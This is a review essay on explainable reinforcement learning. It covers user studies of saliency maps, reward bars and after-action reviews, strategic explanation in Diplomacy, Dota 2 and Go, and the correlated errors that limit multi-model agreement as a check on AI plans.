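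At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted which object the agent would attack. They saw its choice and the explanation only after predicting, so an explanation could help only with later predictions. At the end of the two-hour session, they described how the agent made its decisions. The researchers scored these descriptions on four basic ideas, each worth a quarter of the marks, and made small adjustments for subtle points and errors.

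The group that saw both the maps and the bars described the agent significantly better than the group that saw neither (p = 0.005). The groups that saw only the maps or only the bars did not. Pooled together, participants who saw the bars, with or without the maps, did significantly better than everyone else (p = 0.012). The same comparison for the maps was not significant (p = 0.086). Both pools include the group that saw both explanations, so these comparisons can't show that either explanation works alone.

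The bars did help people notice a flaw in the agent. Only eight participants pointed it out, and all eight had seen the bars. The agent's Q-values included large penalties for damaging its allies, even when it was about to attack an enemy. During training, the agent had sometimes attacked at random and occasionally hit an ally, and its learning algorithm had included the penalties for those accidents in the Q-values. They remained there after training, even though the agent no longer attacked at random. The evidence for a special benefit from the maps is weaker. Of the 15 people who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was close to death, ten had seen the maps, but so had about half of all participants.

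The explanations did not reliably improve prediction. Accuracy varied greatly from one decision to the next, and no group improved over the session. At four of the decisions, at least 75% of the people without explanations predicted correctly, so explanations could add little. At three others, the group without explanations did best and the group with both explanations did worst. In one of these, the agent attacked the enemy with the least health, which is an obvious guess, but some of the people with both explanations tried to consider everything they had seen. That group also ran out of time 17 times, compared with ten for the other three groups combined.

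None of the explanations helped much when the agent did something surprising. In one case, 77% of participants failed to predict that it would attack an enemy elsewhere while a tank was threatening one of its allies. Every group did worse than random guessing on such decisions, which are the ones people most need explained.

### Adding maps or bars to clips

Anderson and colleagues explained single decisions, so their participants had to combine the explanations into a picture of the whole agent. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, started from policy summaries. Their participants watched clips of Pac-Man agents selected either at random or by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, and some also saw saliency maps on the clips. The participants then chose the better of two agents and answered questions about an agent's strategy.

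Seeing clips of important moments clearly helped people understand the agents better than seeing random ones, but adding saliency maps did not significantly improve their performance in most comparisons. The maps may be hard to follow on a moving clip because the viewer has to watch the game and the coloured areas at the same time. The saliency result also agrees with the 4-Towers experiment, where the evidence was weaker for the maps than for the bars.

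*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) combined HIGHLIGHTS clips with reward bars. Participants had to identify an agent's priorities, such as whether a Pac-Man agent prioritized eating normal pills over something else. Both the clips and the bars helped significantly. The task favored the bars because participants were judging which kinds of reward mattered most to the agent. The bars might help less if people had to predict the agent's route.

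### Identifying the agent's goal

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested whether explanations help people identify an agent's goal. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards. One learned to eat dots, one to eat energy pills and ghosts, one to survive, and one to lose a life as quickly as possible. Each of 100 participants saw game states with an explanation of an agent's decision and chose the agent's goal from the four. Every participant answered four questions with each type of explanation, then rated how well it helped them understand the goal.

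| Explanation | Goal identified correctly | Rated understanding (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence stating the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| SARFA saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Participants who saw the list of expected rewards did better than that mainly because they recognised the agent that tried to lose a life about half the time. It was the only agent with negative rewards, so they could identify it by the minus signs. For the other three goals, their accuracy was close to chance.

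With SARFA, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. The same method helped chess players solve more puzzles in Puri and colleagues' trial, so an explanation that helps people find a good move can be useless for identifying an agent's goal. SARFA explains only single actions, which may partly explain the result. Some participants also said the task or the explanations were confusing. But an engineer trying to find out what an agent has learned would face much the same task, and three of the four explanations would be little help.

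The ratings would have been a poor guide to which explanation to use. Participants rated the sentence about the next action almost as highly as the video, although the video led to nearly twice as many correct answers. Their confidence in individual answers was also sometimes misleading. With the sentence, people who felt very confident were right only 20.8% of the time. With the video, confidence rose with accuracy, so people can sometimes tell when they have understood, but this seems to depend on the explanation.

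### Satisfied people who have learned nothing

Many researchers still measure only what people think of an explanation, or don't test it on people at all. Towers and colleagues cite a survey of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, of which only 16 included a user study. Ratings remain common in new work. In *CausalXRL* (2026), participants rated how far they agreed that the explanations helped them understand the agents (4.63 on average) and that they felt able to anticipate the agents' next moves (4.00 on average). The second rating measures how confident participants felt about predicting the agents' moves, not whether they could predict them correctly.

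A good way to test a satisfaction questionnaire is to give some people explanations that contain no information, called placebic explanations. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) did this in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, using chess puzzles with two common tactics, forks and pins. When a participant made a wrong move during practice, the program recommended the right one. One group also read empty comments such as "This move is the most advantageous." Another read comments that pointed out the tactic, such as a pawn attacking the king and a rook at once. A third saw only the recommended move. Everyone then solved new puzzles without help.

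The researchers scored each puzzle by speed and number of moves. Between practice and test, the average score fell by 21% for people who had read empty comments and rose by 2% for those who had read informative ones. On the test, people who had read informative comments did significantly better than those who had read empty ones, but not significantly better than those who had read none. The three groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction, though with only about 30 people in each, this doesn't prove that they were equally satisfied. The questionnaire alone would not have revealed the difference in what people learned.

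*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reports a larger experiment with firmer results, in which 189 people had to choose the best age to start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. They practised on ten cases and then took a test of ten more without help. People who had read informative explanations made significantly smaller errors on the test than those who had read empty ones, and earned larger bonuses than either of the other groups. Participants rated the two kinds of explanation as equally satisfying. The researchers wrote all these explanations themselves, so the experiments are better evidence about questionnaires than about any method of explaining an AI system.

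Shymanski and colleagues also mention an experiment by Chromik and colleagues, in which people rated their own understanding lower after taking a test of it. This suggests that studies that have to rely on ratings could easily be improved by having people use the explanation before asking whether they understood it.

Ratings and performance sometimes improve together. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) tested explanations of how several agents divide up tasks that depend on one another. With the new explanations, participants correctly answered more questions about what the agents would do than with an older method, and they rated the new explanations higher. The higher ratings would not be convincing without the prediction test.

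### Agreeing with bad advice

An explanation can do harm if it makes people accept a recommendation they should have rejected, which researchers call over-reliance. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) notes that in earlier research, explanations improved the joint performance of people and AI in some settings but also encouraged uncritical agreement. It also cites evidence that how explainable a system seems is strongly related to people's trust in it but only modestly related to their accuracy. Even an empty, or "placebic", explanation may be persuasive. Shymanski and colleagues report that in a study by Pias and colleagues, such explanations made people agree with a classifier more often than no explanation did.

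Over-reliance is easy to miss because agreeing with a good agent usually pays off. Suppose the truck's agent recommends the better route on nine mornings out of ten, and a dispatcher with no explanation overrules it at random on one morning in five. The dispatcher then chooses the better route with probability

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$$

If an empty but reassuring explanation persuades the dispatcher to approve every recommendation, the share of correct decisions rises to 0.90. A study that counted only correct decisions would show a large benefit. Yet the dispatcher used to reject one in five bad recommendations and now rejects none. Researchers can detect this only if they include wrong recommendations and report those results separately.

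More trust isn't necessarily better. In the driving study with more than 800 participants, notifications raised trust among some older people. Greater trust helps a passenger if the car drives well, but it could be dangerous if the car is about to make a mistake. The planning group at Dagstuhl therefore wanted explanations to help people develop an appropriate level of trust.

Moll and Dorsch (2025), in *A systematic review of human-centered explainability in reinforcement learning*, reviewed work published between 2017 and 2025 and found that researchers rarely measured whether explanations improved people's decisions. They also distinguish methods that state an explanation from those that give visual or textual cues and leave people to infer the agent's reasoning. Saliency maps clearly belong to the second group, which may be one reason people draw such different conclusions from them.

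Results were mixed or uncertain in the exceptions described so far, including the planning experiments by Eifler and colleagues, the chess trial of saliency maps and the grandmaster study.

Buçinca and colleagues, as summarised by Shymanski and colleagues, argue that easier tests can't replace measuring decisions. They think neither people's ratings nor their scores on tests of how well they understand an AI system are good predictors of how well they perform with it. The 4-Towers experiment makes this plausible, since the people who described the agent best were sometimes the worst at predicting what it would do.

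### Reviewing the agent one decision at a time

In *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues at Oregon State drew a different lesson from 4-Towers. They suspected that people struggled to form a coherent picture of the agent because it had no explicit model of its own, so they built another agent for a custom game based on StarCraft 2. The new agent predicts future states and uses a search tree to choose its purchases.

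In *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021) compared two displays of an agent's decisions in a study of 22 people. The full display included the search tree. The other showed only a tree one step deep, which is all an agent without a model could provide. Both displays came from the same agent so that its decisions would be identical in the two groups.

The researchers counted "explanation-informed" statements, which were remarks about the agent's reasoning at a particular decision that drew on the display. The 11 people with the full tree made 48 of these, and the 11 with the shallow tree made 20. Ten people in the first group made at least one, compared with five in the second. Nine of the first group's statements reported flaws or confusing explanations, as did four of the second group's. For example, one participant noticed that the agent had wrongly predicted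 its opponent's marines. These results are encouraging, but a larger display gives people more to talk about, and a statement could count without being correct.

Dodge and colleagues also noticed that people had to invent their own way of working through the explanations, so the researchers adapted the after-action review, which the US Army developed in the 1970s to discuss training exercises. The method has since spread to medicine and firefighting, and a meta-analysis of 61 studies found a moderate overall benefit. In the version for AI, the reviewer first says what should happen in the next few rounds. After watching them, the reviewer describes what happened and why, sees the agent's explanation, and suggests how the agent could decide better. The reviewer repeats this for other decisions, then sums up what they have learned about the agent.

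Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, tested whether this procedure helps people find flaws. Their 65 participants had experience with strategy games but no background in AI. Everyone saw the same search trees, which contained ten known flaws. One flaw was the agent's prediction that its opponent would have two soldiers of a certain type in the next round, although the opponent's only building for that type could produce just one per round. The researchers had found all ten in the agent's own predictions but exaggerated some that were hard to see.

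| | With the review | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problem reports per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Known flaws found (recall) | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Reports that matched a known flaw (precision) | 17.9% | 11.6% |

All three differences were significant, though the difference in precision was only just so (p = 0.046). The result is some of the best evidence that anything helps people find an agent's flaws, because the task had known answers and both groups had the same explanations. People who used the review found about three times as many of the flaws on average. Khanna and colleagues write that these people were almost six times as likely to find any particular flaw, but that figure is an odds ratio, which makes the difference look larger.

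They still missed more than three quarters of the flaws, and over 80% of their reports did not match any of the ten. Some of those reports may have identified other real problems, since the researchers had told participants that anything they thought was a problem counted as one.

It is unclear which part of the procedure helped. Both groups predicted the agent's actions before seeing them, so prediction can't explain the difference. The review group answered additional questions about why the agent had acted as it did and what it should change, and could label the problems they found. They also had to finish each row of the search tree before moving to another, while the other group could switch between rows freely. Making people search systematically would probably help them find more flaws even without the questions.

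Dodge and colleagues conclude that understanding an AI system is a learning activity, and that researchers should pay more attention to how people work through an explanation than to finding the best format. They compare this to teaching, where a textbook is rarely enough without exercises. The trial supports their view that the procedure is important, but it did not compare formats. Their search-tree study did compare them, and both groups used the after-action review. People with the full tree still made more than twice as many statements that drew on the explanation as the other group, so the format probably matters too, even with a good procedure.

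The result of a review also depends on which decisions people examine. If a dispatcher reviewed the summer-trained agent only on sunny mornings, every choice would look sensible, however carefully the dispatcher answered the questions. Reviews also take time. Participants in the trial spent between 10 and 40 minutes on each of two decisions. That is reasonable for someone deciding whether to rely on an agent at all, but a dispatcher who approves fifty trips a day could review only a few of them.

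## Strategic advice and strategies beyond human skill

The truck has had no opponent so far. Suppose a rival haulier faces the same choice every morning, and two trucks on the bridge delay each other by 2 hours. The bridge is then worth 5.8 if the rival takes the road and 3.8 if the rival takes the bridge as well, while the road is always worth 5.0. If the rival takes the bridge with probability $q$, the two routes are equally good when

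$$5.8 - 2q = 5.0, \qquad q = 0.4$$

One stable arrangement is for each truck to choose at random every morning, with a 40% chance of taking the bridge. A dispatcher who asks why their truck took the bridge on Monday and the road on Tuesday may then find that the agent's inputs were the same on both days. The explanation lies in the rival's habits, which the dispatcher can't see.

The agent might also take the bridge every morning for a month to push a slow-moving rival off it. If the rival held out for 30 mornings, the truck would give up 1.2 on each, and would then need 45 mornings alone on the bridge to earn back the total of 36. Each of the first 30 choices would look like a mistake on its own.

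### Seven sources of complexity and four demands

In *Domain-Level Explainability*, Andrulis, Meyer and colleagues (2020) argue that strategic decisions need a kind of explanation that current methods don't provide, but they don't offer a method of their own. Three of the five authors work at Aleph Alpha, a German AI company. The paper lists seven things that make strategy complicated and finds all of them in Dota 2, the video game in which OpenAI's program OpenAI Five beat some of the best human players.

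| Source of complexity | In Dota 2 |
|---|---|
| Reasoning over space and time | Good moves need planning and coordination |
| Collaboration | Two teams of five compete |
| Decisions under uncertainty | Players have incomplete information |
| Managing resources | Players build up resources that pay off much later |
| Modelling the opponent | Players see little of what the other team does and have to adapt |
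| Planning in real time against an adversary | The program plays top professionals without pauses |
| Huge numbers of actions and states | Up to 80,000 turns, each with up to 170,000 possible actions |

They object to heatmaps over the input partly because people can't take in thousands of stocks, positions and past events at a glance, as they can with thousands of pixels in a photograph. This objection is weaker for chess than for a supply plan, because the board is already a picture. But the first item in the table applies to chess too, since how much an observation matters depends on past and future states that the heatmap doesn't show.

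Andrulis and colleagues also doubt that explanations should be judged by whether they let experts predict the agent, because this test assumes the experts can already judge the right action. In the second game of its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's AlphaGo played a move, now known as Move 37, that went against centuries of Go wisdom and helped it win. Making that move predictable to experts would be far harder than anything researchers in the field had tried.

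The four demands come from scenario planning, a method companies use to prepare for different futures. The truck's dispatcher should be able to see what the agent predicts, including what the rival will do, and to change the scenario and see what follows. The dispatcher should also learn how much of the risk comes from chance and how much from other players, and get a warning when the situation is unlike any the agent has encountered.

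Search trees, counterfactual states and lists of expected rewards already help with the first three. The last is harder. The truck's agent, for example, was trained in summer, and nothing in its estimates indicates that January is different. Andrulis and colleagues hope that reinforcement learning can attach probabilities to scenarios, which traditional scenario planning can't do. But an agent trained against copies of itself learns how often those copies take the bridge, which may differ from how often a real rival would.

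They want so much from explanations because they think a realistic test of a strategy is often impossible, so people need some other reason to trust it. In *AI and Wargaming*, a report for the UK's defence laboratory, Goodman, Risi and Lucas (2020) call explainability "desirable rather than essential" and suggest showing people the simulated games. The difference probably comes from the setting, since staff using a computer wargame can rerun a strange tactic to see what it does, and nobody dies if it fails.

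### LIME on a chessboard

One of the methods that Andrulis and colleagues consider better suited to images is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016. It explains one output of any model by fitting a simple model around it. The program makes many variations of the input by hiding parts of it, runs the original model on each, and looks for a weighted sum that gives similar outputs:

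$$\min_{w,\,b}\ \sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - b - w^{\top} z\bigr)^2$$

Here $z$ is a list of ones and zeros that records which parts are visible, $f(z)$ is the original model's output, and $\pi(z)$ gives more weight to variations close to the real input. The weights $w$ are the explanation. LIME usually keeps only a few weights so that people can read the explanation.

The truck's agent takes the bridge ($f = 1$) only if it sees at least one of the two matching notices that the bridge is open. If all four combinations count equally, the fitted sum gives each notice a weight of 0.5, which is a reasonable split. But the sum comes to 1.25 with both notices and 0.75 with one, when the true output is 1 in both cases, because adding separate shares can't represent "either one will do". Chess also has interactions that such a sum can't represent, since a piece often matters only because of where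 another piece stands.

Suppose LIME showed that a chess network had chosen its move mainly because of the opponent's attacking pieces. That could help a beginner, and it would be mildly reassuring that the network responds to real threats. But experienced players would already see the attack, and the explanation wouldn't help an expert understand a move that seems wrong. *Explaining a chess agents moves using local interpretable model agnostic explanations*, a thesis that adapts LIME to chess and tests it on 102 puzzles, reports results comparable to those of the best existing techniques. Its explanations are intended for novices, which seems appropriate.

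### Friends and enemies in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each command a European great power before the First World War. They all give their orders at the same time, and a player needs 18 supply centres to win. To get them, a player must cooperate for a while with someone they may later attack. In *Explaining Decisions of Agents in Mixed-Motive Games*, Orner, Maksimov and colleagues (2024) first tried feature attribution on the orders, but found the results hard to interpret and missing how the players affect one another. They therefore designed three other explanations, mainly for a version of the game in which players can't talk and have to signal through their moves.

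The first shows what an action does to everyone. The program fixes one player's action $a$, simulates the next turn many times with the others following their usual policies, and averages the result for each player $j$:

$$U_j(a) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[R_j + \gamma V_j(s')\bigr]$$

where $R_j$ is that player's immediate reward and $V_j(s')$ is the estimated value of their new position. For the two trucks, with the rival taking the bridge on 40% of mornings, this gives:

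| Our truck takes | Value to us | Value to the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 5.0 | 4.52 |
| Road | 5.0 | 5.32 |

The choice makes no difference to our company, but the bridge leaves the rival 0.8 worse off. An ordinary Q-value would not show that the move is hostile.

The second explanation estimates which players share interests. The program simulates the game without fixing anyone's action and calculates the correlation between two players' results. A value near 1 suggests that they do well together, while a value near −1 suggests that one gains when the other loses. The third explanation uses arrows on the map to show each other player's most common action. In one example, Austria helps Turkey keep Italy out of Constantinople and attacks Venice. The correlations show that Austria and Italy are enemies, and the averages show that the order hurts Italy and helps Turkey.

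A correlation can mislead, though. The correlation for the two trucks is 0.6, which would make them look like friends. They share an interest in avoiding a jam, but neither is doing the other a favour. Two Diplomacy players could also look friendly because a third player's blunders benefit both.

To test the correlations, Orner and colleagues had two Diplomacy players name the friendliest and most hostile powers on 30 boards. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the correlations scored between 0.66 and 0.81, against 0.55 to 0.58 for random rankings. The correlations agreed with the players about as well as the players agreed with each other. This is encouraging for agents that play like people, as the test assumes they do, but an agent with a strategy beyond human skill might have good reason to judge differently which powers are friendly or hostile.

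In the user study, 23 people who knew the rules rated how willing they were to choose each of two strategies, before and after an explanation. With all three explanations together, 65% became more willing to choose the better strategy and nobody became less willing. With only the arrows, 57% became more willing and 17% became less willing. Participants' self-rated understanding of how the strategy affected friends and enemies rose for 41% with all three explanations, 36% without the arrows, and 23% with only the arrows, though the last result was not significant.

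The full explanation displays expected values, and the "better" strategy was the one with the higher expected value, so a participant could succeed by choosing the larger number. The result for the arrows is more interesting because they don't reveal the answer. But the study included no bad recommendations or empty explanations for comparison, so it can't distinguish understanding from agreement.

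A second study used a game in which three language-model agents, suspected of a robbery, send each other private messages and then declare one another innocent or guilty. The explanations moved participants towards the message with the higher expected value in 73% of cases, which raises the same question. Orner and colleagues left out an equivalent of the arrows in this study, after finding that a language model's single most likely message sometimes led to an outcome that was unlikely in normal play.

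### Unit counts and live commentary

*CausalXRL* received favourable ratings and also included a small prediction test. It uses MicroRTS, a simple strategy game in which two sides gather resources, build barracks, produce units and fight. The board has 256 squares with 27 features each. The program replaces these features with counts, such as the number of blue barracks or red heavy units. For each pair of counts, it estimates how a change in one affects the other with the remaining counts held fixed, and draws an arrow if nearly all the estimates have the same sign. In one position, the arrows linked more blue barracks to more blue ranged units, and more blue ranged units to fewer red heavy units. A few steps later, a ranged unit from a new barracks destroyed a red heavy unit.

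Eight people who had played such games for more than 1,000 hours on average predicted what would happen a few steps later. They got eight out of eight answers right with the arrows and four out of eight with Shapley values. The difference is promising but could be luck. Even if all sixteen answers were independent, a standard test would give a p-value of about 0.08, and the paper calls the evidence exploratory. The method behind the arrows also assumes that its variables include everything relevant, but unit counts leave out where the units are, which must decide many fights.

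*How the Experts Do It* (Dodge, Penney and colleagues, 2017) studied how 16 professional commentators explained ten professional games of StarCraft II. It sorted their 1,024 explanations by the question or questions each one answered.

| Question | Explanations |
|---|---|
| What is happening? | 595 |
| What could happen? | 376 |
| How should one play? | 233 |
| How good was that action? | 112 |
| Why did the player do that? | 27 |
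| Why didn't the player do something else? | 6 |

Commentators hardly ever explained why something happened. Dodge and colleagues suggest that a knowledgeable audience may not need such explanations, or that there isn't time for them. The commentator would have to connect an earlier event to a later one while the game continues. Another likely reason is that commentators can't know what a player is thinking. The count also misses reasons they gave indirectly. When one remarked that an attack forces a player to make more fighters and therefore fewer workers, the audience could work out why the player had so few workers.

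The many forecasts support Andrulis and colleagues' first demand. The commentators also paid attention to hidden information. They could see the whole map, but 36 times they switched to a single player's view, and in 29 of those cases they were judging what that player's scouts had found. Few of the methods for explaining agents show what the agent did not know.

### Trust without explanations

Commentators still assume that a professional's move makes sense to other good players. In *Alien Oracles*, Hill and Blair (2025) expect AI systems to recommend military plans that don't make sense to skilled commanders. They compare this to the Vicksburg campaign of 1863, when General Grant cut his army loose from its supply lines and marched it deep into enemy territory. Sherman, an able general, expected disaster but followed orders, and the city fell.

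In their view, the more creative a plan is, the harder it is to understand at first, and a commander under attack has no time to work through an explanation. The explanation may also be reassuring but have little to do with the computation that produced the plan. They therefore propose having several independently developed AI systems work on the same problem. The commander receives the plan if the systems agree, and people investigate the reasons if they don't. They model this procedure on field artillery, where a crew fires only after separate calculations of the aim agree.

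The argument about time is convincing, since even the after-action review, which helped people find an agent's flaws, took at least ten minutes per decision. The claim that creative plans are incomprehensible has weaker support because it relies on a few famous games. Some moves that are hard to think of are easy to understand once seen. Andrulis and colleagues quote a Dota 2 professional who lost to OpenAI Five. The player had never seen anyone else do what the program did, but said that it "clicks in my head" on sight and that professionals now copy it.

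The proposal also works poorly for the plans it is meant to handle. Only one system may find a really creative plan, as only Grant thought of the march on Vicksburg. The other systems would then disagree, and a person would have to decide whether the plan is brilliant or mad, with no explanation that Hill and Blair would trust. The artillery comparison also leaves out that gunners correct their aim by watching where the shells land. Comparing AI systems shows only how far apart their answers are.

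### Systems that make the same mistakes

Agreement is good evidence only if the systems make different mistakes. Suppose two of them judge whether a plan will work, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong 1% of the time and both are right 81% of the time, so when they agree, they are wrong in 1 case out of 82, or 1.2%. If their errors have a correlation $\rho$, the chance that both are wrong is

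$$e^2 + \rho\, e(1-e)$$

where $e$ is the error rate. With $\rho = 0.77$, this comes to 7.9%, and the two systems are wrong in 8.3% of the cases where they agree. The second opinion has lowered the risk from 10% to 8.3%.

The 0.77 comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It is the average correlation between two models' errors, and the figure for human forecasters is usually between 0.1 and 0.3. The calculation is only an illustration, because forecast errors aren't yes-or-no mistakes. The three models come from competing companies, which is roughly what "independently developed" would mean in practice.

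Other tests also found that models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models on a public leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. The overlap was larger for more accurate models, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more similar as models improve. A commander cannot rely on the systems' confidence either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found, in a small sample of hard questions, that models from two companies both gave some of the same wrong answers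 with high confidence.

All of these are language models answering questions, trained on much the same text. Go programs are a closer match for strategic tasks. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained an opponent to exploit weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest programs. The opponent learned to capture a ring-shaped group of stones that KataGo wrongly treated as safe. Without further training, it also beat two other superhuman programs, though only in 6.1% and 3.5% of games. A Go expert on the team learned the method from the game records and beat KataGo and Leela Zero without a computer's help. A panel of these programs could well have all rated the doomed stones as safe. The weakness is also hard to remove. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that KataGo's developer trained it on such positions, but a new version of the attack still won 56% of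 games against it, even when KataGo searched far more than usual.

Disagreement is more reliable as a warning. At least one of the 15 models had the right answer on 98.4% of the Colombian law questions, so when the majority was wrong, at least one model nearly always dissented. The voting rule could not identify which dissenter was right, and a human reviewer would need some account of the models' reasons to decide.

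Hill and Blair also say that the military has long earned trust through results. But a system for planning wars can't easily build a track record. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, report that researchers have adequately validated few tactical or operational models that aren't based on physics. They add that some uncertainty about an opponent will remain no matter what the system learns, as in rock, paper, scissors.

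### Evidence for and against the user's own plan

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) argues against giving people recommendations to accept or reject. Miller imagines two friends with good judgement. Bluster always tells you the right decision and then defends it, while Prudence asks what you are planning and gives you the evidence for and against it. Most explainable AI, including contrastive explanations, resembles Bluster because it gives reasons for the system's choice and against the alternatives.

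A tool like Prudence might first rule out hopeless options and then let the user choose which of the others to examine. If the dispatcher proposed the road, the tool would show that the road does no damage and has no closures, but takes 1.8 hours longer on average. It would do the same for the bridge. Miller intends this for important decisions that are fairly rare and leave time to think, so it isn't an alternative to Hill and Blair's proposal for a fast-moving battle. Miller also admits that the approach takes more effort and that people may ignore the evidence, as they often ignore explanations.

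Experiments on evaluative AI have given mixed results. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports that people made more accurate decisions with it than with explained recommendations. They followed bad advice less often but missed slightly more good advice. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no significant improvement and little engagement with the evidence.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked at the kind of mistakes people make. They used signal detection theory, which separates how well someone can tell good cases from bad ones ($d'$) from how much evidence they require before saying yes ($c$). If $H$ is the share of good cases they accept, $F$ is the share of bad cases they accept, and $Z$ converts a share into standard deviations, then

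$$d' = Z(H) - Z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[Z(H) + Z(F)\bigr]$$

Two hypothetical officers review plans, half of which are good. One accepts 90% of the good plans and 40% of the bad ones. The other accepts 60% of the good plans and 10% of the bad ones. Both are right 75% of the time and have a $d'$ of 1.53, but $c$ is −0.51 for the first and +0.51 for the second. The first accepts four times as many bad plans as the second. A study that measured only accuracy would miss this difference.

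In the experiment, 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a certain theme, and the AI's advice was right 70% of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People who saw a recommendation required less evidence than people without AI. Their threshold $c$ was 0.19 lower with a bare recommendation and 0.34 lower when it came with an explanation. For people who only explored the evidence, the difference of 0.09 was not significant. They were the slowest, taking 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those given a bare recommendation.

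Benk and Miller treat the lower threshold as a hidden bias. It may have done no harm in this task, because people without AI were very cautious ($c$ was about 1.16) and must have rejected many themes that were there. A lower threshold matters more when a wrong yes leads to deaths. The players were ordinary people solving word puzzles, so the results may not apply to officers or engineers.

Prudence is harder to apply to a strategy beyond human skill, such as Move 37, because no Go professional would have proposed it. Miller allows the tool to add options that the user has not considered, but most of what Go players knew would have counted against the move, and the main evidence for it would have been the program's own estimate. The user would again have to decide whether to believe the program.

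### What Go professionals learned

People may also be able to learn such strategies, as the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's chess concepts tried to do. Go offers a much larger test. Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, examined 1.3 million moves that Korean professionals played between 2014 and 2020. For each move, they had the Go program Leela Zero estimate the player's chance of winning after its own preferred move and after the move the player chose:

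$$\Delta = V(\text{after the program's move}) - V(\text{after the player's move})$$

The average gap was 3.52 percentage points. After AlphaGo's victory in March 2016, professionals could study its moves but had to guess the reasons for them, and the gap hardly changed. In October 2017 Leela Zero became freely available. It showed the moves it had considered, the chance of winning after each, and how it expected play to continue. The gap then fell markedly in the early part of the game. Choi, Kang and colleagues analysed 749,190 moves in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2023) and also found that professionals improved after such a program came out, mostly early in the game.

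Shin and colleagues conclude that people learned from the program's reasoning and not from its moves alone. To rule out a general trend, they used South Korea's military service, which kept some players away from AI programs for 18 to 24 months. Players with access improved after Leela Zero's release, and those without it did not. This is good evidence that access to the program helped, but it doesn't show that the displayed reasoning was responsible, because the same release let professionals play against a superhuman opponent and use it to analyse any position. The essayist Karlsson makes a similar point about the amount of practice this allowed. The study also used Leela Zero for scoring, so a player who merely copied the openings it rated highest would have appeared to improve.

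There is some reason to suspect that professionals were copying the program. They improved in roughly their first 50 moves, but from there to about move 140, the gap after Leela Zero's release was the same as before AlphaGo. Openings recur, so players can memorise what the program does in them. A player who had understood the program's strategy more generally should also have played better in the middle of the game, where positions rarely repeat.
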